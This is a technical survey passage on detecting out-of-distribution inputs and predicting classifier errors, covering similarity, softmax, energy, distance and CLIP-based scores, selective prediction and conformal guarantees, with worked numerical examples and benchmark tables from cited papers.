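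Unlike the other alterations, the imitation species involve a concept shift. The ring counts stayed the same when the measurements doubled, so a given size now goes with a different age. Many doubled animals are easy to flag because they are larger than any in the training data. But a small animal of the larger species can have the measurements of an ordinary medium-sized abalone and fewer rings, and comparing inputs would not reveal the difference.

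### Where the score misleads

The MNIST experiment produced an equivalent case. Some handwritten 5s look like 2s when flipped, and vice versa. Schreyer and colleagues call these images imposters, and SAGE cannot identify them. The score is correct as a measure of similarity, since the flipped 5 does resemble the 2s in the training set, but the label no longer fits. The team reports removing the imposters before the later analysis. However, the number of altered images given there is 64,000, exactly eight versions of all 8,000, so it is unclear whether the published averages include the imposters. They found no imposters in CIFAR-10 and expect them to be rare in complex images. That is plausible for flips and colour effects, but less so for shifts in which the labels themselves change, as with the new threshold for hypertension.

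Reconstruction error can fail to detect blurred photographs. On CIFAR-10, the decoder restored blurred images better than it restored the original training images, presumably because blurring removes the fine detail that is hardest to reproduce. SAGE counts only high errors as unusual, so a blurred image gets a large share on this measure, which raises its score. The distance and confidence of these images were still unusual enough to filter them out. Likewise, distance and reconstruction error revealed the random noise on which the classifier had perfect confidence. These cases are good evidence for combining measures, but the combined score can still miss unusual images. An image with shares of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.95 scores 0.115 and passes a threshold of 0.1, even though two of the three measures place it among the most unusual 4% of the training data.

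A more serious gap is that every shift in the experiments was artificial. Schreyer and colleagues altered test data from the same three collections and tried no data from a second source, such as X-rays from another hospital. Inverting an image or covering it with noise changes it drastically, whereas differences between hospitals can be hard to see and still matter, like those from which a network identified the source of a chest X-ray. An encoder that has learned to keep what is relevant to the diagnosis might discard those differences. The experiments support SAGE as a detector of damaged or distorted inputs, but they don't show how it would score undamaged images from another source.

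Giving users what they need to calculate the score could also expose the training data. They need the encoder, the decoder and the embeddings of all the training data. The decoder turns embeddings back into inputs, so anyone with all three could produce approximate copies of the training examples. This hardly matters for handwritten digits, but for medical images it could expose patients, and for a commercial model it could expose data that the vendor regards as a trade secret. The vendor could keep all three and score the hospital's images itself, but then the hospital would have to send its patients' images to the vendor. Schreyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave a version that protects privacy to future work.

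## The view that data from a different distribution should be detected

A similarity score leaves users to decide how much unfamiliarity they will accept. OOD detection goes a step further and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each input came from the training distribution. The verdict still rests on a score. A detector calculates a number S(x) for the input x and compares it with a threshold λ:

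x is ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and OOD if S(x) < λ

Developers usually set λ so that 95% of ID data passes. This requires no OOD data, which helps because developers seldom know what foreign data will arrive. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, Diers and Pigorsch (2022) stress that practical systems need a decision on whether data is OOD as well as a score, since software must either use or reject a prediction.

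### Why unknown classes have to be caught

The best argument for OOD detection concerns semantic shift. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", so any answer it gives for an airplane is wrong, and making it better at telling cats from dogs does not help. Rejecting the airplane therefore loses no correct answer, whereas rejecting a badly lit cat may lose one.

*Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. A self-driving car should slow down or stop when it meets a deer if its training data contained no deer. A model trained on older lung data cannot diagnose a new disease such as COVID-19, so it should pass the case to a doctor. In both examples, a safe response is possible without identifying the unfamiliar thing.

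The argument also affects what should count as a different distribution. Images from a new scanner literally come from a different distribution, so a detector that flagged all of them would be right by definition, but it would be useless to a hospital whose model works well on them. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that most researchers therefore want the detector to catch semantic shift and the classifier to handle covariate shift. They also offer a broader definition, in which the detector should catch inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This allows for exceptions such as a high-risk medical model that should make predictions only for inputs just like its training data. Under this definition, two users of the same model could disagree about which inputs to flag.

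Several neighbouring tasks have similar names:

- Outlier detection looks for the observations that differ most from the rest of a given dataset, without a separate training set.
- Novelty detection looks for test inputs that belong to no training class, and does not have to classify the others.
- Anomaly detection treats all normal data as one group and looks for any departure from it, such as a scratch on a factory part.
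- Open-set recognition requires a model to classify the known classes correctly and reject the unknown ones.

Yang and colleagues regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as essentially the same problem, tested differently. Researchers in open-set recognition usually hold back some classes of one dataset, while those in OOD detection bring in other datasets. The difference between OOD detection and outlier detection matters more. A rare disease that appears twice in the training set is an outlier there, but a third case from the same source is still in-distribution.

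### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC is the chance that an OOD detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and four OOD images, with higher scores meaning more familiar. Eighteen of the ID images score above 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0.3. The OOD images score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2.

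There are 20 × 4 = 80 pairs of an ID and an OOD image. The 18 high-scoring ID images rank above all four OOD images, which gives 72 correctly ordered pairs. The ID image at 0.6 ranks above three OOD images and the one at 0.3 ranks above one, so the AUROC is 76/80 = 0.95. The threshold must be 0.6 to accept 95% of the ID images (19 of 20). One of the four OOD images also passes, so FPR95 is 25% despite the high AUROC.

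The detector's usefulness depends on how common OOD inputs are, although neither number does. Suppose a classifier that is right on 90% of known images receives 900 of them and 100 images of unknown classes. Without a detector, it gets 90 known images and all 100 unknown ones wrong, an error rate of 19%. The detector from the example flags 45 known and 75 unknown images. If the flagged known images are no harder than the rest, the classifier makes about 111 errors in the remaining 880 answers, or 12.6%. If only 10 of the 1,000 images are of unknown classes, the detector flags about 50 known images and seven or eight unknown ones, so only 13% of the flagged images are of unknown classes.

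### Scores from the classifier's output

A neural classifier first calculates one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The simplest OOD score is the largest of these probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline. The score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. The probabilities themselves were misleading, since a digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because the classifier's confidence in real digits was usually higher. The baseline did much worse when the OOD data were close to the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained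 on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC for telling words in blogs from words in the newspaper was only 0.61.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed replacing the softmax probability with a quantity called energy. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

Low energy counts as familiar. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on how large the logits are. The two scores can therefore rank the same images differently, as in this invented example:

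| Image | Logits for cat, dog, truck | Largest softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 2 | 0.88 | −10.13 |
| B | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96 | −4.04 |

Image B is more familiar when measured by softmax confidence, but image A is more familiar when measured by energy. Image A has strong features of both a cat and a dog, which lowers the confidence in either. Image B has weak features of a cat and even weaker features of anything else. Adding 6 to each of B's logits would lower its energy to −10.04 and leave its confidence at 0.96.

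In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a confidence of 1.0 to an in-distribution image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six out-of-distribution datasets, using energy instead of confidence reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, so the gain was mostly at strict thresholds.

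Liu and colleagues argue that energy reflects how probable an input is, because training lowers the energy of the training images. But the usual training loss is −ln p_y, where y is the correct class, and it stays the same if every logit rises by the same amount. The loss therefore doesn't force familiar images to have larger logits overall, though in practice they often do.

### Distances between embeddings

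Other detectors use the embedding f(x) that the network computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the mean embedding μ_c of each training class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings spread around their class means. Their score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

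M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

This distance accounts for how much the embeddings normally vary in each direction. If their standard deviations along two uncorrelated axes are 1 and 10, a departure of 5 gives a squared distance of 25 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second.

With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, the softmax baseline detected 32% of out-of-distribution house-number images. The plain Mahalanobis score detected 55%. Most of the improvement over the baseline came from two additions, which raised the detection rate to 96%. One was a small change to each image that increases its score, and the other was a weighted sum of scores from several layers of the network.

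The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings. Sun, Ming and colleagues tested this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) and found that it did not hold. For their own score, which doesn't need the assumption, they scale all embeddings to length one and use the distance from the new embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training embeddings, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. SAGE uses a similar distance as one of its three measures. The table gives the share of foreign images accepted (FPR95, in per cent) when all four scores used the same CIFAR-10 classifier.

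| Score | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN) | Scenes (iSUN) | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 60 | 45 | 55 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| Energy | 54 | 10 | 28 | 55 | 43 | 38 |
| Mahalanobis | 9 | 68 | 6 | 23 | 84 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 28 | 19 | 25 | 27 | 48 | 29 |

Nearest neighbours had the best average but did not come first on any of the five datasets. The Mahalanobis score was excellent on house numbers and the worst of the four on places, so a developer who had tested it only on house numbers would have greatly overestimated it. The way the network is trained also affects the results. When Sun and colleagues used supervised contrastive learning, which trains the network to place images of the same class close together, the average FPR95 for nearest neighbours fell from 29% to 11%.

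The ranking of the scores does not hold on every benchmark. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these scores measure something other than membership of a distribution, but it still describes the largest softmax probability as highly competitive, even on newer and harder tests.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Networks that differ only in their random seed can agree on held-out data and diverge on new data. For someone choosing one network this is a problem, but a detector can use the divergence as a warning. A common measure of it is

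disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c is the entropy of a prediction, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. Suppose one network gives probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and another gives the reverse. Their average is 0.5 for each, with an entropy of 0.69, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33. The disagreement is therefore 0.37 (from unrounded values). If both networks give 0.5 for each animal, the disagreement is zero. Softmax confidence in the average prediction is 0.5 in both cases and can't tell them apart.

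The first case suggests an image on which the training data allowed the networks to differ. The second suggests that the image is ambiguous in itself, such as a blurred picture of an animal. But networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. If they all rely on the same shortcut, they will agree on an out-of-distribution image that contains it.

### Training on sample outliers

All the scores so far work with a model that has seen only ID data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also show the model examples of what it should reject. Their method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to give correct labels for ID images and equal probabilities to all classes for a separate collection of outliers. For K classes, the loss is

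L = average over ID images of [ −ln p_y(x) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ −(1/K) Σ_c ln p_c(x′) ]

Here λ is a weight, not the detection threshold, and was 0.5 in the image experiments. With ten classes, the second bracket has its minimum value of 2.30 when every class has a probability of 0.1. It rises to 4.15 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each, so training pushes the network away from such confident answers on outliers. After training, the detector uses the largest softmax probability as before.

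For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, removed any that were also in CIFAR, and tested on other datasets. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 0.731 to 0.879. The effect on classification accuracy was negligible.

The benefit extended to outliers quite unlike the samples. For example, a classifier of house numbers that had seen ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. But when the team used images distorted with noise as sample outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Yang and colleagues also note that results depend heavily on how the sample outliers relate to the real ones.

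Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. Their extra loss term penalises ID images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. This controls the overall size of the logits, which the ordinary loss does not constrain. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure with softmax and 33% for energy without training on outliers.

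Diers and Pigorsch leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to separate its softmax outputs on in-distribution images from those on photographs of food. They chose food photographs because the creators of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset had withdrawn it.

### When foreign images get a higher likelihood

Generative models seem better suited than classifiers to detecting data from a different distribution. They estimate p(x), the probability density of the inputs, and such data should get a low estimate. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Glow, a model that can calculate exactly the density it assigns to an image. The paper gives densities in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

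Glow, a generative model, assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles it was trained on. It averaged 3.386 bits per value on its training images, 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits between the two test sets corresponds to a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density. A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits. The same happened with two other types of generative model, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

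Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the variance of the data. House-number images have a similar average to CIFAR-10 images but vary less around it, and they fall where the model's density is high.

A model can assign a high density to an image and still rarely produce such an image. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that almost every series of tosses is one of them. Information theorists call these sequences the typical set. Like the sequence of 100 heads, an image can have a higher density than anything in the training data and hardly any chance of occurring.

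One repair therefore flags an image if its likelihood is unusual in either direction:

flag x if | −log p(x) − average of −log p over ID data | > ε

This typicality test can detect the house numbers because their likelihood is too high, but not images from another distribution whose likelihood is close to that of the training data. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on ImageNet, the model gave CIFAR-10 images only a modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet images, so the test has only a small difference to detect.

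Another repair compares two generative models. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, describe how researchers train one on the original data and the other on copies corrupted so that only general background statistics survive. The score is the likelihood ratio, in logarithms:

score = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models assign the background the same likelihood, it cancels in the ratio, and what remains depends on the object. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has log-likelihoods of −7,000 and −7,400 under the two models, and a house number has −5,000 and −4,950. The house number has the higher plain likelihood, but the photograph has the higher log ratio, 400 against −50. The ratio is also unaffected by converting an image's colours to another coding system. The conversion changes the image's density, which can alter the ranking of images, but it changes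 both densities in the ratio by the same factor. A suitable background model is difficult to find. Some versions train it on a broad collection of images instead of corrupted copies, but Montazeran and Köthe consider a truly comprehensive collection unattainable.

They use the gradient, which measures how strongly an image would change the model's parameters if training continued with it. Images from a different distribution tend to produce larger gradients. They obtained nearly perfect AUROC on almost all pairs of datasets, using Glow models whose training they had stopped early. The datasets included faces, traffic signs and house numbers, which differ from one another far more than an unknown lung disease differs from a known one.

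### Detectors built on vision-language models

Most recent detectors for images start from a model pretrained on a wide range of images, usually CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP turns an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" into embeddings that are close together if the two match. A user can therefore build a classifier by listing the names of its classes, and an image that matches none of them may be out-of-distribution.

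*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes one such method, NegLabel, which searches a large vocabulary for words whose embeddings are far from those of the class names and adds them as labels for things outside the known classes. An image counts as ID to the extent that it matches the class names better than these negative labels. Suppose an image of an airplane has similarity scores of 4 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". With only these labels, the softmax probability of "cat" is 0.73. If the negative label "aircraft" is added with a score of 9, the combined probability of "cat" and "dog" falls below 0.01.

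*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel reached an average AUROC of 0.948 and an average FPR95 of 23.8% with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as ID data, a larger version of CLIP and four foreign datasets. The paper reports still better results for its own way of choosing the words. The share of foreign images that NegLabel accepted ranged from 1% for photographs of plants and animals to 40% for textures, perhaps partly because textures are harder to name than animals.

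Language models can also generate the negative labels. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting unknown objects within a scene, uses a language model to generate candidates and discards those too similar to the known classes, such as "school bus" and "sofa". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, object that such methods rely too much on knowledge about words. Their detector uses a multi-round conversation with a language model that can also process images, and they report significant improvements on a dataset of food photographs.

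*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) presents MM-Log, a detector that doesn't use negative labels. MM-Log uses the original CLIP and a copy adapted to the known classes with a few labelled images. Each model produces an embedding of the image and a text embedding for each class. For each class, MM-Log adds up the four possible image–text similarities, and it then calculates the energy of these sums. An out-of-distribution image may match a class in the adapted model because of a shortcut, but to get a high total it must also match that class in the original CLIP. The detector accepted 46% of out-of-distribution images when it used the adapted model alone, 43% with the original alone, and 19% with the sum of all four similarities.

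Tamang and colleagues compared MM-Log with earlier CLIP-based detectors, including CoOp from 2022 and CMA and FA from 2025. They used ImageNet as the in-distribution (ID) data. Far out-of-distribution (OOD) data, such as textures and scenes, are clearly different from the known classes, while near OOD data belong to unknown classes that resemble known ones.

| Detector | Far OOD: AUROC | Far OOD: FPR95 | Near OOD: AUROC | Near OOD: FPR95 |
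|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 0.90 | 44% | 0.82 | 62% |
| CMA | 0.91 | 39% | 0.87 | 53% |
| FA | 0.93 | 31% | 0.84 | 57% |
| MM-Log | 0.96 | 19% | 0.89 | 41% |

FPR95 has clearly improved in both columns since 2022, but near OOD data remain difficult. On NINCO, the hardest of these datasets, MM-Log still accepted 59% of the foreign images. A new disease would present the lung model with this kind of problem, because it will probably look more like a known disease than like a texture or a landscape.

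Using CLIP also changes what it means to call an input out-of-distribution. The input is outside the list of classes that the user chose, but CLIP was probably pretrained on many pictures of its class. This helps when a deer is in front of a car, because CLIP can recognise the deer even though the car's classifier has no label for it. It helps less with a disease that nobody had described when CLIP was trained.

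## The view that the model's errors should be predicted instead

Failure detection predicts whether a given model's output for a given input is wrong, whatever the cause. An OOD detector that flagged every input from a different distribution would still give a hospital no warning of the model's mistakes on the hospital's ordinary patients. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that failure detection is the real task of a runtime monitor, a program that works alongside a model and rejects outputs that seem unsafe. They see OOD detection as a stand-in for this task, based on the belief that a model has learned exactly what its training data contain.

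### The scope of a model

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs that it gets right:

scope of f = { x : f(x) is the correct answer for x }

The ideal monitor accepts every input inside the network's scope and rejects all others. A second network trained on the same data will make different mistakes, so it has a different scope and needs a different monitor. An ideal OOD detector would be the same for both networks because it depends only on the data.

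The scope and the training distribution overlap, but neither contains the other. An OOD detector may therefore reject an unfamiliar input that lies inside the scope, such as a heavily brightened photograph of a cat that the network still recognises. Losing the correct answer makes the system less useful but no more dangerous. The detector can also let an error through by accepting a familiar input that lies outside the scope, such as an unaltered photograph of a frog that the network mislabels. Hodge and colleagues describe how such an error can arise in a car. In their example, developers choose the training settings with the best overall score, but with those settings the model happens not to learn one particular traffic sign.

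A model cannot correctly classify an input from a class it was not trained to recognise, so a detector that rejects such inputs discards no correct answers. The detector can still miss errors, because it is not meant to catch confusion between known classes.

Guérin and colleagues also object that "out of distribution" has no natural cut-off. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step and measured the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. If the images at factor two count as OOD, a perfect detector discards four correct answers for every error it catches. If they count as ID, it accepts them all, and the error rate is three times that on the originals. The images themselves don't determine where the cut-off should be, so whoever builds the benchmark has to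 choose it.

One could call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition is unambiguous, but that it depends on the model and can't be applied to a single image. The model's scope can be applied to a single image, because the network's label for each image is either right or wrong. But it can still be unclear which. Guérin and colleagues ask whether the brightest version of one photograph still shows a dog, and if nobody can tell, nobody can say whether "dog" is the correct label.

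### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To find out how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (house numbers) as ID data. They combined each with nine OOD datasets and two network architectures, which gave 54 scenarios. Three of the OOD datasets contained unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail.

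They simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting every OOD image and accepting every ID image. They measured its recall, the share of the network's errors that it rejected, and its precision, the share of rejected answers that were wrong. On unknown classes the precision was 1, because the network is always wrong about a class it wasn't trained on. The median recall was below 0.93, so in most of these scenarios the perfect detector accepted more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was even lower for altered images and adversarial attacks, and precision also dropped.

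The brightness figures show how this happens. The network makes 630 errors on 10,000 original images and 4,480 on 10,000 images at factor three. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the images at factor three, which removes 4,480 of the 5,110 errors (88%) but also discards 5,520 correct answers.

Recall also depends on how common foreign inputs are. If 10,000 images of unknown classes are added to the 10,000 originals, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 are added, it catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. The benchmark results therefore overstate the share of errors that OOD detection would catch in a system that rarely receives foreign inputs.

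The second experiment compared six real monitors. Four use the network's output, either the largest softmax probability or energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. The other two, the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, use embeddings. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest possible boxes around the training embeddings and rejects anything outside them. Guérin and colleagues tested every pair of monitors for a consistent difference across the 54 scenarios, once for detecting OOD images and once for detecting errors. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images, and the benefit of ReAct was easier to see on errors. The tests show which differences are consistent, but they don't measure how many more errors a developer would let through by relying on the OOD ranking.

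The choice of what counts as in-distribution can reverse the ranking of two scores. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared the largest softmax probability with GradNorm, a score based on gradients. The softmax score's FPR95 was about 28 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as in-distribution, but about 17 points better when only the correctly classified ones did.

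After their last experiment, Guérin and colleagues recommended fitting a monitor only to training examples that the model classifies correctly. Developers usually fit it to all the training data, including the examples that the model gets wrong. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images tend to lie far from the rest of their class, so a few of them can greatly enlarge the boxes of Outside-the-Box. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but takes almost no extra work. Guérin and colleagues tried this only with Outside-the-Box, which is unusually sensitive to stray points. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, also fit their error detector only to training images that the model classifies correctly.

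### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model with a monitor answers only when the monitor's score passes a threshold, and otherwise leaves the case to a person or a slower model. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images, and we rank them from the most to the least confident. The fifth, eighth and tenth labels are wrong. Lowering the threshold accepts more of the list:

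| Labels accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10–40% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. A user who can tolerate a 15% error rate could let the classifier answer seven of the ten cases. Reducing coverage can also raise the risk. Going from 70% to 50% raises it from 14% to 20%, because this discards two correct labels and keeps the wrong one.

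The area under the curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, calculates it as the average of the risks R₁ to R_N after accepting one label, two labels and so on:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

In the example, the AURC is 0.128. If all three errors came last, it would be 0.065, the lowest possible value for a classifier with three errors in ten. Shin and Kim use the difference, here 0.063, which they call the excess AURC. Without this correction, a more accurate classifier would get a better AURC even if its confidence were no better at picking out its errors.

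A threshold that works on a small set of labelled images may do so by chance. Gogulapati therefore uses the errors among the accepted images to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. He considers 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of images, and sets each limit strictly enough that all 315 hold at once with 95% probability. Even with no errors among the accepted images, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes at least 171 of them, since 0.95¹⁷¹ is just below 0.05/315.

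A threshold on the entropy of the softmax probabilities met the 5% error target with 1,000 labelled images and a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93% accurate. It accepted 85% of the test images, and about 2% of those were misclassified. A simple distance between embeddings ranked errors less well, and with 250 labelled images no threshold on it could be certified to meet the target. All these certificates assume that future images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

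### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee without refusing to answer. The model returns a set of labels instead of one, and the method controls how often the set contains the correct label. In the simplest version, developers take n labelled examples that played no part in training. For each one they calculate how badly the model did, for example as one minus the probability it gave to the correct label. They choose a tolerated share of misses, α, and sort the n values. The cut-off q is the value at position

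⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counted from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every label whose value is at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest value. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than q is at least 90%. This holds even for a poor model, though it produces larger sets. After a shift, however, the model may give correct labels much lower probabilities. The new values then gather near the top of the ranking, and there is no longer a guaranteed limit on how often they exceed q.

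The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested it on vision-language models under distribution shift. The sets held 27 labels on average and contained the correct label for 86% of inputs overall, but never for the worst class. For the 47% of inputs whose sets had at most five labels, the sets averaged 2.3 labels and contained the correct label 88% of the time. The 88% is only an observed rate, because the guarantee applied to the population before inputs were selected by set size.

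Guarantees can still hold after a shift if developers know enough about it. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) certifies selective risk under covariate shift. It assumes that the relation between inputs and errors stays the same and that no input becomes more common by more than a fixed factor, and it requires unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. Under such conditions, developers can reweight the old errors. In the earlier example of the two towns, group B grew from a tenth of the patients to half, so its 40% error rate gets a weight of 5. Group A shrank from nine tenths to half, so its 5% error rate gets a weight of 5/9. The expected error rate is 5 × 0.1 × 40% + 5/9 × 0.9 × 5% = 22.5%, which matches the 77.5% accuracy in the second town.

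The old data contain no examples of an unknown class, so there are no errors on that class to reweight. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from earlier impossibility results that a guarantee under arbitrary shifts requires either assumptions about the structure of the problem or allowing the model to leave some inputs unanswered.

### Errors and foreign inputs in one test

Recent comparisons confirm that a score that is good at finding foreign inputs can be useless for finding errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested scores on 56 versions of one network architecture, trained on ImageNet in different ways. The table gives the AUROC for three of them. The GRAM score is based on statistical relations between features in many layers of the network.

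| Score | Wrong answers against right ones | Foreign images against correctly classified ones | Foreign images against misclassified ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Softmax confidence is the best of the three at finding errors, but it often fails to separate misclassified familiar images from foreign ones. GRAM separates foreign images equally well from correctly classified and misclassified familiar images, but it finds errors no better than chance.

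Shin and Kim found the same advantage for softmax confidence when the known classes stayed the same but the images changed, for example because they were corrupted or were drawings. On one network, the average AUROC for finding errors was 0.854 for softmax confidence, 0.774 for energy and 0.423 for the Mahalanobis distance, which is worse than guessing. Their detector, CANARY, supplements softmax confidence with the image's distance from the training images of the predicted class. It first removes the main directions of variation between embeddings, because these mostly separate the classes and softmax confidence already reflects them. By excess AURC, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The gains in AUROC were modest, from 0.854 to 0.855 on that network and from 0.832 to 0.841 on a weaker one. CANARY can't detect a shifted image that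 looks typical of the wrong class. SAGE has the same problem with the flipped 5s that it mistakes for ordinary 2s.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, report similar results for networks that recognise human actions from video and motion data. Softmax confidence detected errors better than the energy score on three of four datasets, and the two were nearly equal on the fourth. The researchers also explain that outlier exposure improves OOD detection but does not help detect errors, because it compresses the range of confidence on familiar inputs and so makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

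A system that has to handle both errors and foreign inputs might therefore use two scores. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an answer only if a familiarity score passes one threshold and softmax confidence, used to judge correctness, passes another. They calculate the AURC by counting both accepted misclassified images and accepted foreign images as errors. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, where lower numbers are better. Their training method, SURE+, combines stronger variation of the training images with changes to the optimisation.

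| Training | Scores | AURC with near OOD data | AURC with far OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Softmax alone | 0.202 | 0.368 |
| Standard | Softmax and GRAM | 0.201 | 0.313 |
| Standard | Softmax and nearest neighbours | 0.197 | 0.335 |
| SURE+ | Softmax alone | 0.173 | 0.314 |
| SURE+ | Softmax and nearest neighbours | 0.173 | 0.253 |

The second score helped considerably with far OOD data, such as digits and textures, but hardly at all with near OOD data, where better training helped much more than any second score. The calculation also favours two scores because it uses the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage. A second threshold can always be set so low that it rejects nothing, so adding one can't make the result worse.

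Testing both tasks together can also change which model a developer prefers. CutMix, a training method that pastes pieces of one image into another, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 77.8% and made handwritten digits easier to detect as foreign. But it also weakened the link between confidence and correctness, which raised the AURC from 0.202 to 0.258 with near OOD data and from 0.368 to 0.427 with far OOD data.

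### The reply from OOD researchers

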